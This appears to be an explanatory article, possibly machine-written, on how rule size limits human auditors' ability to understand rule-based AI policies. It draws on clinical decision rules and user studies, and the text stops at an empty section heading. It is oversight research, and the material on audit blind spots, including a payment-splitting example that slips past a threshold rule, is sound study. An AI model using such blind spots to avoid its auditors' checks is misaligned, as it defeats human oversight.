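# How large a rule-based AI policy can get before human auditors stop understanding it

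## Rule-based AI policies and why clinical decision rules are evidence about them

In artificial intelligence, a policy maps each situation a system may face to the action it takes. The term is standard in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, and is unrelated to the written policies of companies or governments. Many policies are stored in neural networks as numbers that nobody can read. A rule-based policy is written as if-then rules, a decision tree or a points score, so anyone who has the text can look up what the system will do.

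Rule-based policies appeal to auditors, the people who check a system before or while it runs, because auditors can read the rules. But how well they can understand a policy depends on its size. A person can take in three rules at a glance, but a policy with three thousand may be too large for anyone to understand, even if each rule is clear. Evidence about where that limit lies comes from experiments in which people work through rule models of different sizes, and from several decades of medicine, where clinicians build, memorise, apply and cut down short decision rules.

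### One policy in four forms

A payment system, for example, must either release each payment or hold it for a human check. It can test whether the amount is over 500, whether the recipient is new to the customer, and whether the money is going abroad. Each of these tests, when used in a rule, is called a condition. The policy is to hold payments over 500 that go abroad or to a new recipient, and to release everything else.

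A decision list puts the rules in order, and the first that applies decides:

1. If the amount is 500 or less, release.
2. Otherwise, if the recipient is new, hold.
3. Otherwise, if the payment is going abroad, hold.
4. Otherwise, release.

A rule's meaning depends on its position in the list. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) explains that a rule takes effect only if every earlier condition was false, so conditions interact in ways that no single line shows. Rule 3 mentions only the destination, but it applies only to payments over 500 to a known recipient, because rules 1 and 2 handle the rest. Someone who reads rule 3 alone as "abroad, so hold" has misread the policy.

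A decision set has no order, and each rule applies on its own:

- If the amount is over 500 and the recipient is new, hold.
- If the amount is over 500 and the payment is going abroad, hold.
- If the amount is 500 or less, release.
- If the recipient is known and the payment stays in the country, release.

Every line is now true by itself, but the set repeats conditions and has seven where the list has three. Researchers generally consider sets easier to interpret than lists because they are flatter, according to *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020). But Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) describe two faults of sets in *No silver bullet*. Rules can overlap, so that two of them prescribe different actions in the same situation, and they can leave gaps where no rule applies. Adding "if the recipient is new, hold" to the set above would put a payment of 20 to a new recipient under one rule to hold and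 another to release. Deleting the last rule would leave a payment of 900 to a known recipient at home with no action. Neither fault can arise in a list that ends in "otherwise". Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no method for learning decision sets that guarantees freedom from both faults, so an auditor has to check a set for them.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in an action. Each test or action is a node:

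- Is the amount over 500?
  - No: release.
  - Yes: is the recipient new?
    - Yes: hold.
    - No: is the payment going abroad?
      - Yes: hold.
      - No: release.

This tree has seven nodes (three tests and four actions), and one can read each path from the top to an action as a rule. It looks like the decision list turned on its side because every test has a branch that leads directly to an action. In larger trees, both branches usually lead to more tests.

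A points score adds points for each finding and triggers the action when the total reaches a threshold. In this example, an amount over 500 is worth 2 points, a new recipient 1 and a foreign destination 1, and the system holds the payment at 3 or more. A large domestic payment to a known recipient scores 2, as does a small foreign payment to a new recipient, so the system releases both. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general method as giving each feature a weight, taking a sum and comparing it with a fixed threshold. The score is the most compact of the four versions, and checking a single case takes only addition, but the reader has to work out which combinations reach 3.

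### Where the rules come from and what an auditor wants

People write some rule-based policies by hand, as a bank's fraud team might write the one above. An algorithm can also learn a tree or a set of rules directly. In distillation, engineers first train a neural network, then train a small, readable model to imitate it. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) distinguishes direct learning from distillation for reinforcement learning in general.

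Machine-made policies can be far larger than any a person would want to write. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), the tree distilled from a network that controls switching in a power grid has 199 nodes, of which 100 are actions, and its longest path runs through 18 tests. The paper contrasts it with a random forest, a large collection of trees that vote, which had 190,628 nodes, and says that by comparison "a single tree can be inspected". That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show that a person who inspects 199 nodes will understand them. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) likewise uses the number of end points in a tree as a proxy for interpretability. Only experiments on readers can show whether such a count tracks what they can do.

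A tree distilled from a network can choose different actions from the network. The grid tree picks the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states. An auditor who reads the tree has read the policy if the operator runs the tree itself. But if the operator runs the network and provides the tree as a description of it, the description gives the wrong action in more than one in five test states.

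An auditor reviewing a single case wants to know what the system will do, why, and what would have had to be different for it to do something else. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev define the last two exactly. An answer to "why" is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the action whatever the other facts are, where minimal means that no fact can be removed from the set without losing that property. An answer to "why not" is a minimal set of facts whose change could alter the action. For example, when a payment of 900 is going abroad to a known recipient, the path through the tree checks that the amount is over 500, that the recipient is known, and that the payment is going abroad, and then the system holds it. The system holds every large payment that goes abroad, whether or not the recipient is known, so the correct "why" includes only the amount and the destination, two of the three facts on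 the path.

When a path has only three conditions, the unnecessary ones are easy to spot. But Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite proofs that the number of unnecessary conditions can grow arbitrarily large as the number of features grows, and they argue that in most cases a person will not manage to find a shorter explanation than the path. Even in their example of a small tic-tac-toe tree with five features, two features are enough to settle the result. They propose using software to compute the shorter explanation, which in their experience runs fast enough to be practical. An auditor working without such software can follow a path correctly and still not know the reason for the action, even in a small policy.

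Judging the policy as a whole is harder than judging single cases. The auditor has to determine whether there is any situation in which the policy does something it should not.

None of this applies to the written guidelines that companies give language models, such as an instruction to be careful with large payments to strangers. The model itself interprets the text and chooses an action, so an auditor could understand every word and still not know what the system will do.

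### The Ottawa ankle rules

A clinical decision rule is a short rule or points score, derived from patient data, that guides a test, a treatment or a diagnosis. *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*, which concerns a rule for neck injuries, requires such a rule to have at least three variables from the patient's history, the physical examination or simple tests. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) repeats a distinction between directive rules, which recommend an action, and assistive rules, which give a probability and leave the decision to the clinician. A directive rule is a policy in the sense used here, and an assistive rule becomes one once somebody attaches a threshold and an action to it.

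The two Ottawa ankle rules, which date from 1992, are directive. They govern whether a patient with an injured ankle or foot gets an X-ray.

The clinician orders an ankle X-ray if the patient has pain around the malleoli, the bony knobs on either side of the ankle, together with any one of these:

- tenderness at the back edge or tip of the outer malleolus;
- tenderness at the back edge or tip of the inner malleolus;
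- inability to walk four steps, both just after the injury and in the emergency department.

The clinician orders a foot X-ray if the patient has pain in the midfoot together with any one of these:

- tenderness at the base of the fifth metatarsal, the long bone behind the little toe;
- tenderness at the navicular, a bone on the inner side of the midfoot;
- the same inability to walk four steps.

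Otherwise, the patient does not get an X-ray. Like the payment policy, each rule requires one condition plus at least one from a short list of others. The two rules have seven distinct conditions in total, counting the walking test once.

Doctors wanted the Ottawa ankle rules because they were X-raying many ankles that weren't broken. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle* (Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues, 2003) reports that most patients who came to an emergency department with a sprain had an X-ray, but fewer than 15% had a fracture. Cowley and colleagues add that the doctors had often thought a fracture highly unlikely. A single X-ray is cheap, but the volume made the total expensive, and patients waited longer. Since a missed fracture is worse than an unnecessary X-ray, the designers tuned the rules to miss almost no fractures and accepted many unnecessary X-rays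 in return. NICE, England's clinical guideline body, now instructs clinicians to use the rules for anyone over five with a suspected ankle fracture.

### Why medicine is the nearest evidence

Clinical rules are explicit, like a rule-based AI policy, and are used by trained professionals for whom a mistake has consequences. Mistakes about an ankle are among the less serious ones. Clinicians use other rules to decide who needs imaging after a neck injury or how to triage chest pain. Medicine stands out most because researchers have counted the mistakes. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* lists the field's standards for such rules, including clearly defined findings, proof that different examiners obtain the same findings, measured accuracy, and a test on new patients.

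In the largest single test of the ankle rules, *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (1995), Stiell, Wells and colleagues taught the rules to more than 200 physicians at eight Canadian hospitals, using a one-hour lecture, handouts, pocket cards and posters. They compared the year before the teaching with a year after it, covering 12,777 patients in all. The share of patients sent for an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%. Physicians interpreted the ankle rule correctly in 97.1% of cases and complied with it in 95.3%. Those two figures may be too high, because they come from forms that the physicians filled in for only 77% of patients. An earlier study, *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993), found less agreement on how to interpret the original version of the ankle rule, with a kappa of 0.56 on a scale where 0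 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The 1995 trial also distinguished faults in the rules from faults in their use. The researchers followed up 1,301 patients who had not been X-rayed and found that seven had a fracture. The physician had applied the rules correctly in only one of those seven cases. The most common misreadings were ignoring tenderness on the inner side of the ankle and pressing along too little of the bone on the outer side, where the examination should cover the lowest six centimetres. Bachmann and colleagues pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients and found that the rules themselves had wrongly cleared 47 (0.3%).

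Evidence of this quality is a small part of a very large literature. In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) estimate that nearly 250,000 articles presenting new clinical prediction models, including statistical formulas as well as readable rules, had appeared by 2024. For 1995 to 2020, they estimate that about 148,000 articles developed a model and about 36,000 tested one on a different population or period. Only a third of the regression-based development articles in their sample printed the final model. The useful evidence for an auditor comes from the minority of rules that are short, published in full and tested with working clinicians.

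### Where the comparison is weak

A clinician applies a rule to one patient at a time, whereas an auditor has to judge it for every patient it could be applied to. A clinician using the Ottawa rules checks at most seven findings, but seven yes-or-no findings can combine in 128 ways, and twenty can combine in more than a million. Clinicians don't have to survey those combinations, because researchers test a rule by trying it on patients and counting the missed fractures, as the 1993 study did with 1,485 patients. We can therefore learn a good deal from clinical evidence about whether trained people can use a rule of a given size, but much less about whether they would notice a bad one. Auditors also work under easier conditions. An emergency physician is busy and may be working from memory, while an auditor has the text and hours to study it, so an auditor might still understand a rule that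 clinicians struggle to apply.

Clinical rules are also very small. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* found a median of six predictors across 120 models that researchers had tested on new data, whereas the grid-control tree has 99 tests. There is less clinical evidence about longer rules because conciseness is one of the standards a clinical rule has to meet. Developers have had good reason not to give emergency physicians rules with forty conditions, so there are few failures at that size to learn from.

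Finally, a clinician applies the ankle rules once per injury, whereas an AI may apply its policy thousands of times in sequence. An error rate of 0.3% is excellent for a single decision, but over a thousand independent decisions it means three errors on average and a 95% chance of at least one. In practice the decisions are seldom independent, because each action changes the situation for the next. The payment policy above releases any payment of 500 or less. A thief who wants to send 900 abroad to a new recipient can send 450 twice, and the system will follow its rules correctly in releasing both payments. An auditor who checked one payment at a time would find nothing wrong with the policy.

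## Choosing what the auditor must be able to do, and measuring the policy

An auditor who claims to understand a policy may mean that they can follow it on one case, that they can recite it, or that they know of no situation in which it goes wrong. A policy can be small enough for one of these and far too large for another, so a size limit means little unless it specifies what the auditor must be able to do.

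### A refund agent with six rules

An online shop runs a software agent that answers refund requests. The agent can refund the customer, refuse, or refer the request to a member of staff. It tests five yes-or-no conditions: whether the amount is over 500, whether the account is under 30 days old, whether the customer has returned the item, whether the account has a fraud flag, and whether the customer has had an earlier refund. Its policy is a decision list:

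1. If the account has a fraud flag, refer.
2. Otherwise, if the amount is over 500 and the customer has not returned the item, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the account is under 30 days old and the customer has had an earlier refund, refer.
4. Otherwise, if the customer has returned the item, refund.
5. Otherwise, if the amount is over 500 and the customer has had an earlier refund, refer.
6. Otherwise, refund.

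Rule 5 can never apply. A request reaches it only if the customer has not returned the item, because rule 4 pays everyone else, and rule 2 has already refused every such request over 500. Whoever wrote rule 5 presumably wanted a person to review large refunds for customers who had already had one. As written, the agent will pay such a customer 800 without asking anyone if the item has been returned, the account is at least 30 days old and there is no flag. Moving rule 5 above rule 4 would fix this and change the decision in exactly one of the 32 situations that five yes-or-no conditions can produce.

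### Six tasks for an auditor

Suppose a customer with a year-old account and no fraud flag returns an item worth 800, and has had a refund before. To work out the decision, the auditor goes down the list until a rule applies. Rules 1 to 3 don't apply, so the agent refunds the money under rule 4. To check a proposed decision, such as a colleague's claim that the agent would refer this request under rule 5, the auditor has to see that rule 4 applies first. A counterfactual question changes one condition. If the customer had not returned the item, the agent would refuse the refund under rule 2. If the account were two weeks old, the agent would refer the request under rule 3. If the customer had not had an earlier refund, the agent would still refund the money.

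Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) built their experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* on these three tasks, which they call simulation, verification and counterfactual. Participants could see the rules throughout. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a reason to keep counterfactual questions separate from the rest. The person has already seen the original case and its outcome before predicting what the change will do, which gives them a starting point.

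Some studies of AI policies test only the first of these abilities. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants looked at states of the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, inferred which action the tree would choose, and after four trials rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. This design can show whether people can follow the tree, but not whether they would notice a bad branch. If someone overlooked one and still gave a high trust rating, their trust would be misplaced.

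An auditor may also have to recall the rules without the text, for instance when watching an agent's decisions as they happen. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) limits its medical checklists to six rules, which it describes as a conservative upper bound for a checklist that stays easy to memorise. This limit is a design choice, not the result of a memory test. It also applies to checklists, where a clinician counts the true items in any order. An auditor recalling the refund policy has to remember the order of the rules too, since swapping rules 4 and 5 changes what the agent does.

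Finding a wrong rule is different from working out a decision. Rule 5 makes sense when read alone, and an auditor could correctly work out the decision for a thousand requests without learning that the rule is dead, because no request ever ends there. The auditor also has to know what the shop wants. Paying 800 to a customer with an earlier refund is a mistake only because somebody meant to prevent it, and that intention isn't stated in the policy.

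The last task is to state what the whole policy never does. It is easy to show that the agent never refunds more than 500 for an item that the customer has not returned, because every such request stops at rule 1 or rule 2, and neither pays a refund. It is harder to see that "The agent never refunds more than 500 to a customer with an earlier refund" is false, because the auditor has to trace a returned item past rules 1, 2 and 3 to rule 4, and ignore rule 5, which seems to support the claim.

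*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) precisely defines several questions about a whole policy, including which conditions must hold whenever the policy takes a given action, which conditions don't affect that action, and in how many situations the policy takes it. The refund agent refuses only when the amount is over 500, the item has not been returned and there is no flag. Account age and earlier refunds don't affect whether it refuses. Of the 32 possible situations, the agent refers 19, refunds nine and refuses four.

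The form of the policy affects how hard such questions are to answer. Audemard and colleagues proved that a computer can efficiently answer all nine of the questions they studied for decision trees, but that every one is NP-hard for decision lists, which means that no known method stays fast on every long list. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, found the same contrast for the question of why a policy chose an action, though their software answered it very quickly on lists of the kind people use in practice. These proofs concern how the difficulty grows as policies get larger, and a person can still check six rules on paper with a 32-row table. But the proofs give a reason to doubt that an auditor can find a reliable shortcut for long lists by reading more carefully.

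### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

This kind of understanding is usually called simulatability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes it as a person's ability to take the input and the model and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton distinguishes two senses of the term, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single output. The two can differ greatly in a decision tree, because a reader follows only one path. A full tree with ten tests on every path contains 1,023 tests, but a person reads only ten of them to reach one decision. The power-grid tree described earlier has 99 tests, but no decision takes more than 18.

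How hard it is to work out a decision, check one or answer a counterfactual question depends mainly on the length of a path through the policy. Recalling the policy, finding a wrong rule and stating what the policy never does depend on the whole policy. A tree can therefore grow until it is impossible to audit without becoming harder to apply. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

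*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports an online survey in which accuracy varied with the task, even though the trees were small. The trees sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish and had between 3 and 11 end points. Respondents were right 97.6% of the time when they classified an animal and 96.0% of the time when they checked whether a tree agreed with a statement about a class. Accuracy was 87.7% when they had to say which facts about an animal would need to change, or stay the same, for the tree to put it in a different class. It fell to 72.8% when they had to find something unusual about a class, such as a bird that does not fly.

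The comparison is imperfect because the last task used specially built trees and 17 of the 69 respondents answered only the classification questions. The gap is still large, and it was larger for beginners. On the hardest task, students scored 64% and data-mining experts 89%. Piltaver and colleagues also found that the depth of the end point needed for an answer had the strongest effect on how long people took. The number of end points also mattered, and its effect was closer to that of depth in tasks that required reading more of the tree. A limit based on the classification results would have been too high for anyone who had to discover something in the tree.

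### Counting rules, conditions and situations

The simplest measure is the number of rules, which is six for the refund agent. However, policies with different numbers of rules can make the same decisions. Rule 5 can be deleted without changing any decision, and rule 4 can then be deleted too, because rule 6 also refunds. The remaining four rules make the same decisions as the original six in all 32 situations.

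Conditions per rule, which *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) calls rule width, measures how much a reader must hold in mind to apply one rule. The refund agent's rules have widths of 1, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 0, so the maximum is two and the total is eight. Audemard and colleagues define the size of a decision list as this total. Distinct variables are the different facts the policy uses, each counted once, and the refund agent has five.

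With k yes-or-no variables there are 2^k situations, so there are 32 here. Adding another variable doubles the number, even if it appears in only one rule. Testing one quantity at several thresholds adds fewer situations than separate yes-or-no variables would. For example, testing the amount at both 100 and 500 creates three bands, not four combinations. Facts about the world can also rule situations out. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) includes such background knowledge in its definitions, and gives the example that an unemployed person can't have a salary over 50,000. If the shop never gave refunds in an account's first 30 days, a new account with an earlier refund could not exist. Only 24 situations would remain, and rule 3 would be dead, like rule 5.

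Path length is the number of tests between the start and the action. It's easiest to see in a tree, and this one makes the same decisions as the refund list:

- Is there a fraud flag?
  - Yes: refer.
  - No: has the customer returned the item?
    - Yes: is the account under 30 days old?
      - No: refund.
      - Yes: has the customer had an earlier refund?
        - Yes: refer.
        - No: refund.
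    - No: is the amount over 500?
      - Yes: refuse.
      - No: is the account under 30 days old?
        - No: refund.
        - Yes: has the customer had an earlier refund?
          - Yes: refer.
          - No: refund.

The tree has 15 nodes, seven of them tests, and its longest path has five tests. It has no branch for rule 5 because no situation leads there. In the list, a reader who reads each rule in full goes through all six rules and eight conditions for a request that ends at rule 6.

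Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, turns Lipton's distinction into two counts: the number of conditions a reviewer must read to audit the complete model, and the average number consulted for one prediction. Writing out all eight paths of the refund tree as rules takes 29 conditions, because the paths repeat the tests they share, while the list needs only eight. These counts overstate how much easier the list is to audit, because the eight printed conditions leave out what each rule's position adds to its meaning.

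The average number of conditions per decision depends on which cases are included. Across all 32 situations, it is 3.2 for the list and 2.3 for the tree. But half of those situations have a fraud flag and stop at the first test, and presumably few real customers have one. Without the flagged situations, the averages rise to 5.4 and 3.6. Krishnamoorthy averages over test cases, and an auditor should likewise use real requests if the shop can supply them.

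A named concept is an intermediate term that the policy defines once and then uses in its rules. Lage and colleagues call it a cognitive chunk, and distinguish named chunks from those that recur without a name. The refund policy defines no such terms. It could define a "risky account" as one that has a fraud flag, or that is under 30 days old with an earlier refund. Rules 1 and 3 would then become one rule, "refer risky accounts". The reader would have one fewer rule but one more definition, which a count of rules would leave out. The merger would also change the policy slightly. If the new rule came first, the agent would refer one kind of request that it now refuses.

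### Overlapping rules

Two rules overlap when some situation satisfies the conditions of both. A list of n rules has n(n−1)/2 pairs that might overlap, so the refund agent's list has 15 and a list of 60 rules has 1,770. In the refund list, 14 of the 15 pairs overlap. Rules 2 and 4 do not, because one requires that the item is not back and the other that it is. In ten of the 14 overlapping pairs, the two rules prescribe different actions, and only their order determines what the agent does. Siala and colleagues call this negative overlap, and their software checks decision sets for it by going through the pairs of rules with different actions.

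An auditor who compared every pair of rules by hand could still miss the fault in rule 5. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* measures overlap as the share of one rule's cases that another rule also covers. Eight situations satisfy rule 5. Rule 2 covers four of them and rule 4 covers the other four, so each overlap is 50%. Compared with either rule alone, rule 5 seems to have half its situations left, but rules 2 and 4 together leave it none. Software can detect this by checking whether any situation satisfies rule 5 but none of rules 1 to 4. Siala and colleagues use the same kind of check to find out whether the default rule of a decision set can ever apply.

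None of these counts includes layout, which can change how quickly people answer questions about the same rules. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reports a study in which 338 people answered questions about a set of 18 rules over eight features, such as which prediction was most common among the rules that matched a given value. People took a little over 40 seconds to answer that type of question when the rules were written as ordinary text, and about 19 seconds less when the same rules were laid out with a column for each feature. Accuracy was close to 100% either way.

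### Measures taken from running the policy

The counts so far work poorly for comparing a tree with a points score or a small neural network, because the last two have no rules to count. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure that applies to all three, the runtime operation count, and tested it on 1,000 people. It is the number of elementary operations a program performs when running the model on one input. At each branch of a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached an end point, and makes a comparison to decide which way to go. Their example tree needs 17 operations for an input that ends at depth 5 (6 arithmetic, including look-ups, and 11 logical) and 32 for one that ends at depth 10 (11 arithmetic and 21 logical). That is three operations per branch plus two, presumably for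 a last look-up and check at the end point.

By this formula, the longest path in the refund tree takes 17 operations and the shortest, for a flagged account, takes five. Within trees, the count ranks decisions exactly as path length does. It becomes useful for comparing a tree with a model that multiplies and adds. But it measures effort too simply, because it treats all operations as equal work. A third of the operations at each branch check whether the branch has ended, which a person looking at a drawn tree can see without a separate step. Like path length, the count covers only the part of the policy that one input uses.

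*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses one proxy for each of Lipton's senses to compare thousands of AI policies without recruiting readers. The time a computer takes to choose an action represents the work of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes represents the work of reading the whole policy.

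Comparing policies on either number is meaningless if one runs through an optimised software library and another doesn't, because a single library command may contain hundreds of multiplications. Kohler and colleagues therefore first "unfold" each policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program that performs every operation explicitly, one after another. For example, their unfolded policy for a simulated car on a hill computes three weighted sums, one for each possible action, and compares them to find the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same type gave almost the same measurements even when their numbers of parameters were very different.

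After unfolding, the two proxies gave conflicting results, as Lipton had predicted. Trees did better than neural networks on time, but a network could do better on program size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues take this, and the agreement with earlier user studies, as support for their method, though the support is indirect because nobody read the policies.

Inference time ignores any part of the policy outside the path taken, and it treats what is quick for a processor as quick for a person. A computer multiplies by −30.830 about as easily as it compares an amount with 500, but a person finds the multiplication harder. Program size covers the whole text but doesn't measure how its parts interact. Swapping rules 4 and 5 would fix the refund agent without changing its program's length, while longer variable names would add bytes and might well make the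 program easier to read.

Kohler and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. If a program contains a loop whose length depends on the situation, its unfolded size changes from one step to the next. Measuring one step also doesn't reflect that a person supervising an AI may have to read the policy many times before a task is finished. The refund agent has this second problem on a small scale, because each refund it pays changes "earlier refund" to yes for that customer's next request.

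### Matching measures to tasks

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* calls for user studies to find out which metrics correspond to human understanding. Until more are done, an auditor can at least avoid using a measure of one path to justify a claim about the whole policy.

| What the auditor must do | Measures that fit | Refund agent | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
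| Work out one decision | Path length; operation count; inference time after unfolding | Tree: at most 5 tests, 17 operations. List: at most 6 rules, 8 conditions | How hard each test is for a person |
| Check a proposed decision | The same | The same | Whether the reader follows the path or simply accepts the proposal |
| Answer a counterfactual question | Path lengths of the original and the changed case | Tree: at most 5 tests each | How much of the first path the reader can reuse |
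| Recall the rules without the text | Rules; conditions per rule; named concepts | 6 rules; at most 2 conditions; no named concepts | The order of the rules; how familiar the terms are |
| Find a wrong rule | Total conditions; pairs of rules; program size after unfolding | 8 conditions; 15 pairs | Faults that involve three or more rules; what the policy is meant to achieve |
| State what the policy never does | Distinct variables; distinct situations | 5 variables; 32 situations | Situations that cannot occur; the effects of repeated decisions |

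## How well people follow rules that are in front of them

In most experiments on reading rules, participants consider single cases. They work out a decision, check a proposed one or answer a counterfactual question, usually with the rules on the screen, so memory plays little part. Most participants are members of the public who signed up online to earn a few dollars. A professional auditor would have more training and more at stake, but the experiments can still show which aspects of a rule set's size slow readers down and which lead to mistakes.

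### Ten lines and five concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, ran six experiments on decision sets with 900 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The rules described aliens, so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. Three experiments used rules about the meals that aliens like, and the other three used rules with the same logic about the medicines that would treat them. For example, one rule might be that an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. A dictionary beside the rules listed the foods or drugs in each category.

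In each domain, the first experiment varied the size of the set, which had 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. The second put 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts into a four-line set. Some versions named each concept and defined it on its own line, and others wrote it out in full wherever a rule needed it. The third varied how many times the facts about the alien appeared in a six-line set, from two to five. Each person took part in one experiment and answered the three kinds of question: which meal or medicine would suit the alien (simulation), whether a suggested one would (verification), and whether that verdict would change if one fact about the alien were different (counterfactual).

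Participants had to answer three practice questions correctly before starting, and those who got any wrong were given a second set of three. More than half failed both sets. Lage and colleagues also excluded six people who spent over five minutes on one question, which left 367 of the 900 participants. Some of those who failed were probably rushing to collect their $3, but the researchers think the material was also hard for lay people. The results therefore come from people who could already use a decision set.

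The regressions estimate how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0* |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6* |
| One more concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more appearance of the relevant facts | 1.9* | 0.9* |
| Verification instead of simulation (size experiment) | 10.5 | 4.1* |
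| Counterfactual instead of simulation (size experiment) | 21.0 | 13.7 |

The starred estimates are not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Lage and colleagues write that the significant effects of lines and output terms were in the meals experiment, but according to the p-values in their regression table, they were in the medicines experiment. The table is more reliable, and in any case the estimates for lines are almost the same in the two experiments.

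Readers thus took eight or nine seconds longer with 10 lines than with 2, and about 24 seconds longer with five concepts than with one. The design of the experiments explains much of this difference. According to the longer report by Lage and colleagues, each fact about the alien appeared three times in the size experiment however many lines the set had, so a longer set mostly gave people more lines to skip. In contrast, they needed every concept to answer. People therefore take roughly one second to skip a rule and closer to six seconds to apply one.

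Names slowed people down, although Lage and colleagues had expected them to save time by replacing long clauses with short labels. A reader has to find the label's definition, work out whether it holds, and return to the rule. Each label also appeared only twice, so it saved little reading. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the result holds for familiar concepts and for ones the rules use often. They also cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate terms sometimes made people faster. For a policy as short as the refund agent's, the slowdown is a reason not to introduce a term such as "risky account" just to save a line.

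Repeating the relevant facts made little difference. Lage and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers have worked to reduce overlap between rules, and suggest that they might do better to reduce length and limit new concepts. That advice holds for someone answering questions about one case, but an auditor looking for conflicting rules still has to consider every overlap.

### Size and mistakes

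None of the changes in size significantly affected accuracy. The estimated effect of the number of lines was close to zero in both domains. The reported p-values are consistent with a small effect, such as a fall from 95% correct with 2 lines to about 93% with 10, but not with a large one. Output length came closest to having a significant effect, with slightly lower accuracy for longer outputs in both domains, but the difference was not significant after the correction.

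The type of question mattered much more. In the size experiments, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question when the topic was medicines, and about a fifth when it was meals. At those odds, a person who got 95% of simulation questions right would get about 80% of counterfactual ones right. Counterfactual questions had only two possible answers, so guessing makes the gap look smaller than it is.

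A counterfactual question requires checking the original case and the changed case, then comparing the results. But the second check can't explain the whole drop. Someone who made each check independently with 95% accuracy would get the comparison right about 90% of the time, counting the cases where two mistakes cancel out. Participants were also at least as accurate on verification questions, which need only one check, as on simulation questions. Perhaps they lost track of the first result while working on the second, although the experiments didn't test this.

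Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, which may have hidden some effects of size. They believe participants took longer on questions they might otherwise have got wrong. In their pilot studies, a time limit made accuracy much lower, because people guessed as time ran out rather than give no answer. An auditor with a fixed number of hours to review a long policy works under conditions closer to those of the pilots than those of the main experiments.

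Slack and colleagues did find that people's accuracy fell with the size of the model. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, another online platform, and kept the 930 who solved a simple addition and confirmed that they had tried. Each participant worked through three models that took two to five numbers and gave a yes or no. The first was a decision tree, drawn as a diagram. The second was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The third was a small neural network, laid out as several pages of similar arithmetic.

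Participants first worked out a model's answer for one input. They then said what the answer would be after a small change to one of the numbers. For the two arithmetic models, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blank spaces for new ones. Someone guessing would have had a 50% chance of getting either question right and a 25% chance of getting both right.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
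|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% for the neural network on changed inputs is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. For trees, accuracy fell clearly as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues saw no clear trend within either of the other two models, possibly because each covered a narrower range of operation counts. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a single network. At three operations per branch plus two, a path through a tree would need about 33 branches to exceed 100 operations. Nobody in the study saw a tree that deep, so the failures may be due to the arithmetic rather than the number of steps.

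The two studies' accuracy results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies made different things larger. Within trees, more operations means a longer path and so more comparisons to get right, whereas participants given ten lines instead of two mostly had more to ignore. The results from Piltaver and colleagues' trees of animals, described earlier, fit this account, since the depth of an end point affected reading time more than the number of end points did.

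Path length can't be the full explanation, though. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, adding concepts also meant more work to reach an answer, and it didn't change accuracy either. Screening probably accounts for much of the rest. Lage and colleagues kept 41% of their recruits, all of whom had shown that they could do the tasks, while Slack and colleagues kept 93% and acknowledge that some participants may not have understood the two arithmetic models. People who barely understand a format are likely to make more mistakes as the number of steps grows, whereas trained readers who can take more time can often handle the extra steps without making more mistakes. An auditor should resemble the screened group, but a firm can't assume this of a new auditor without checking, since more than half of Lage and colleagues' recruits didn't get into that group.

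Slack and colleagues' participants also did as well on changed inputs as on original ones when they used a tree. This doesn't contradict the poor results on counterfactual questions, because participants only had to trace the tree again and report the new answer, without comparing it with the old one.

### Sets, lists, trees and tables

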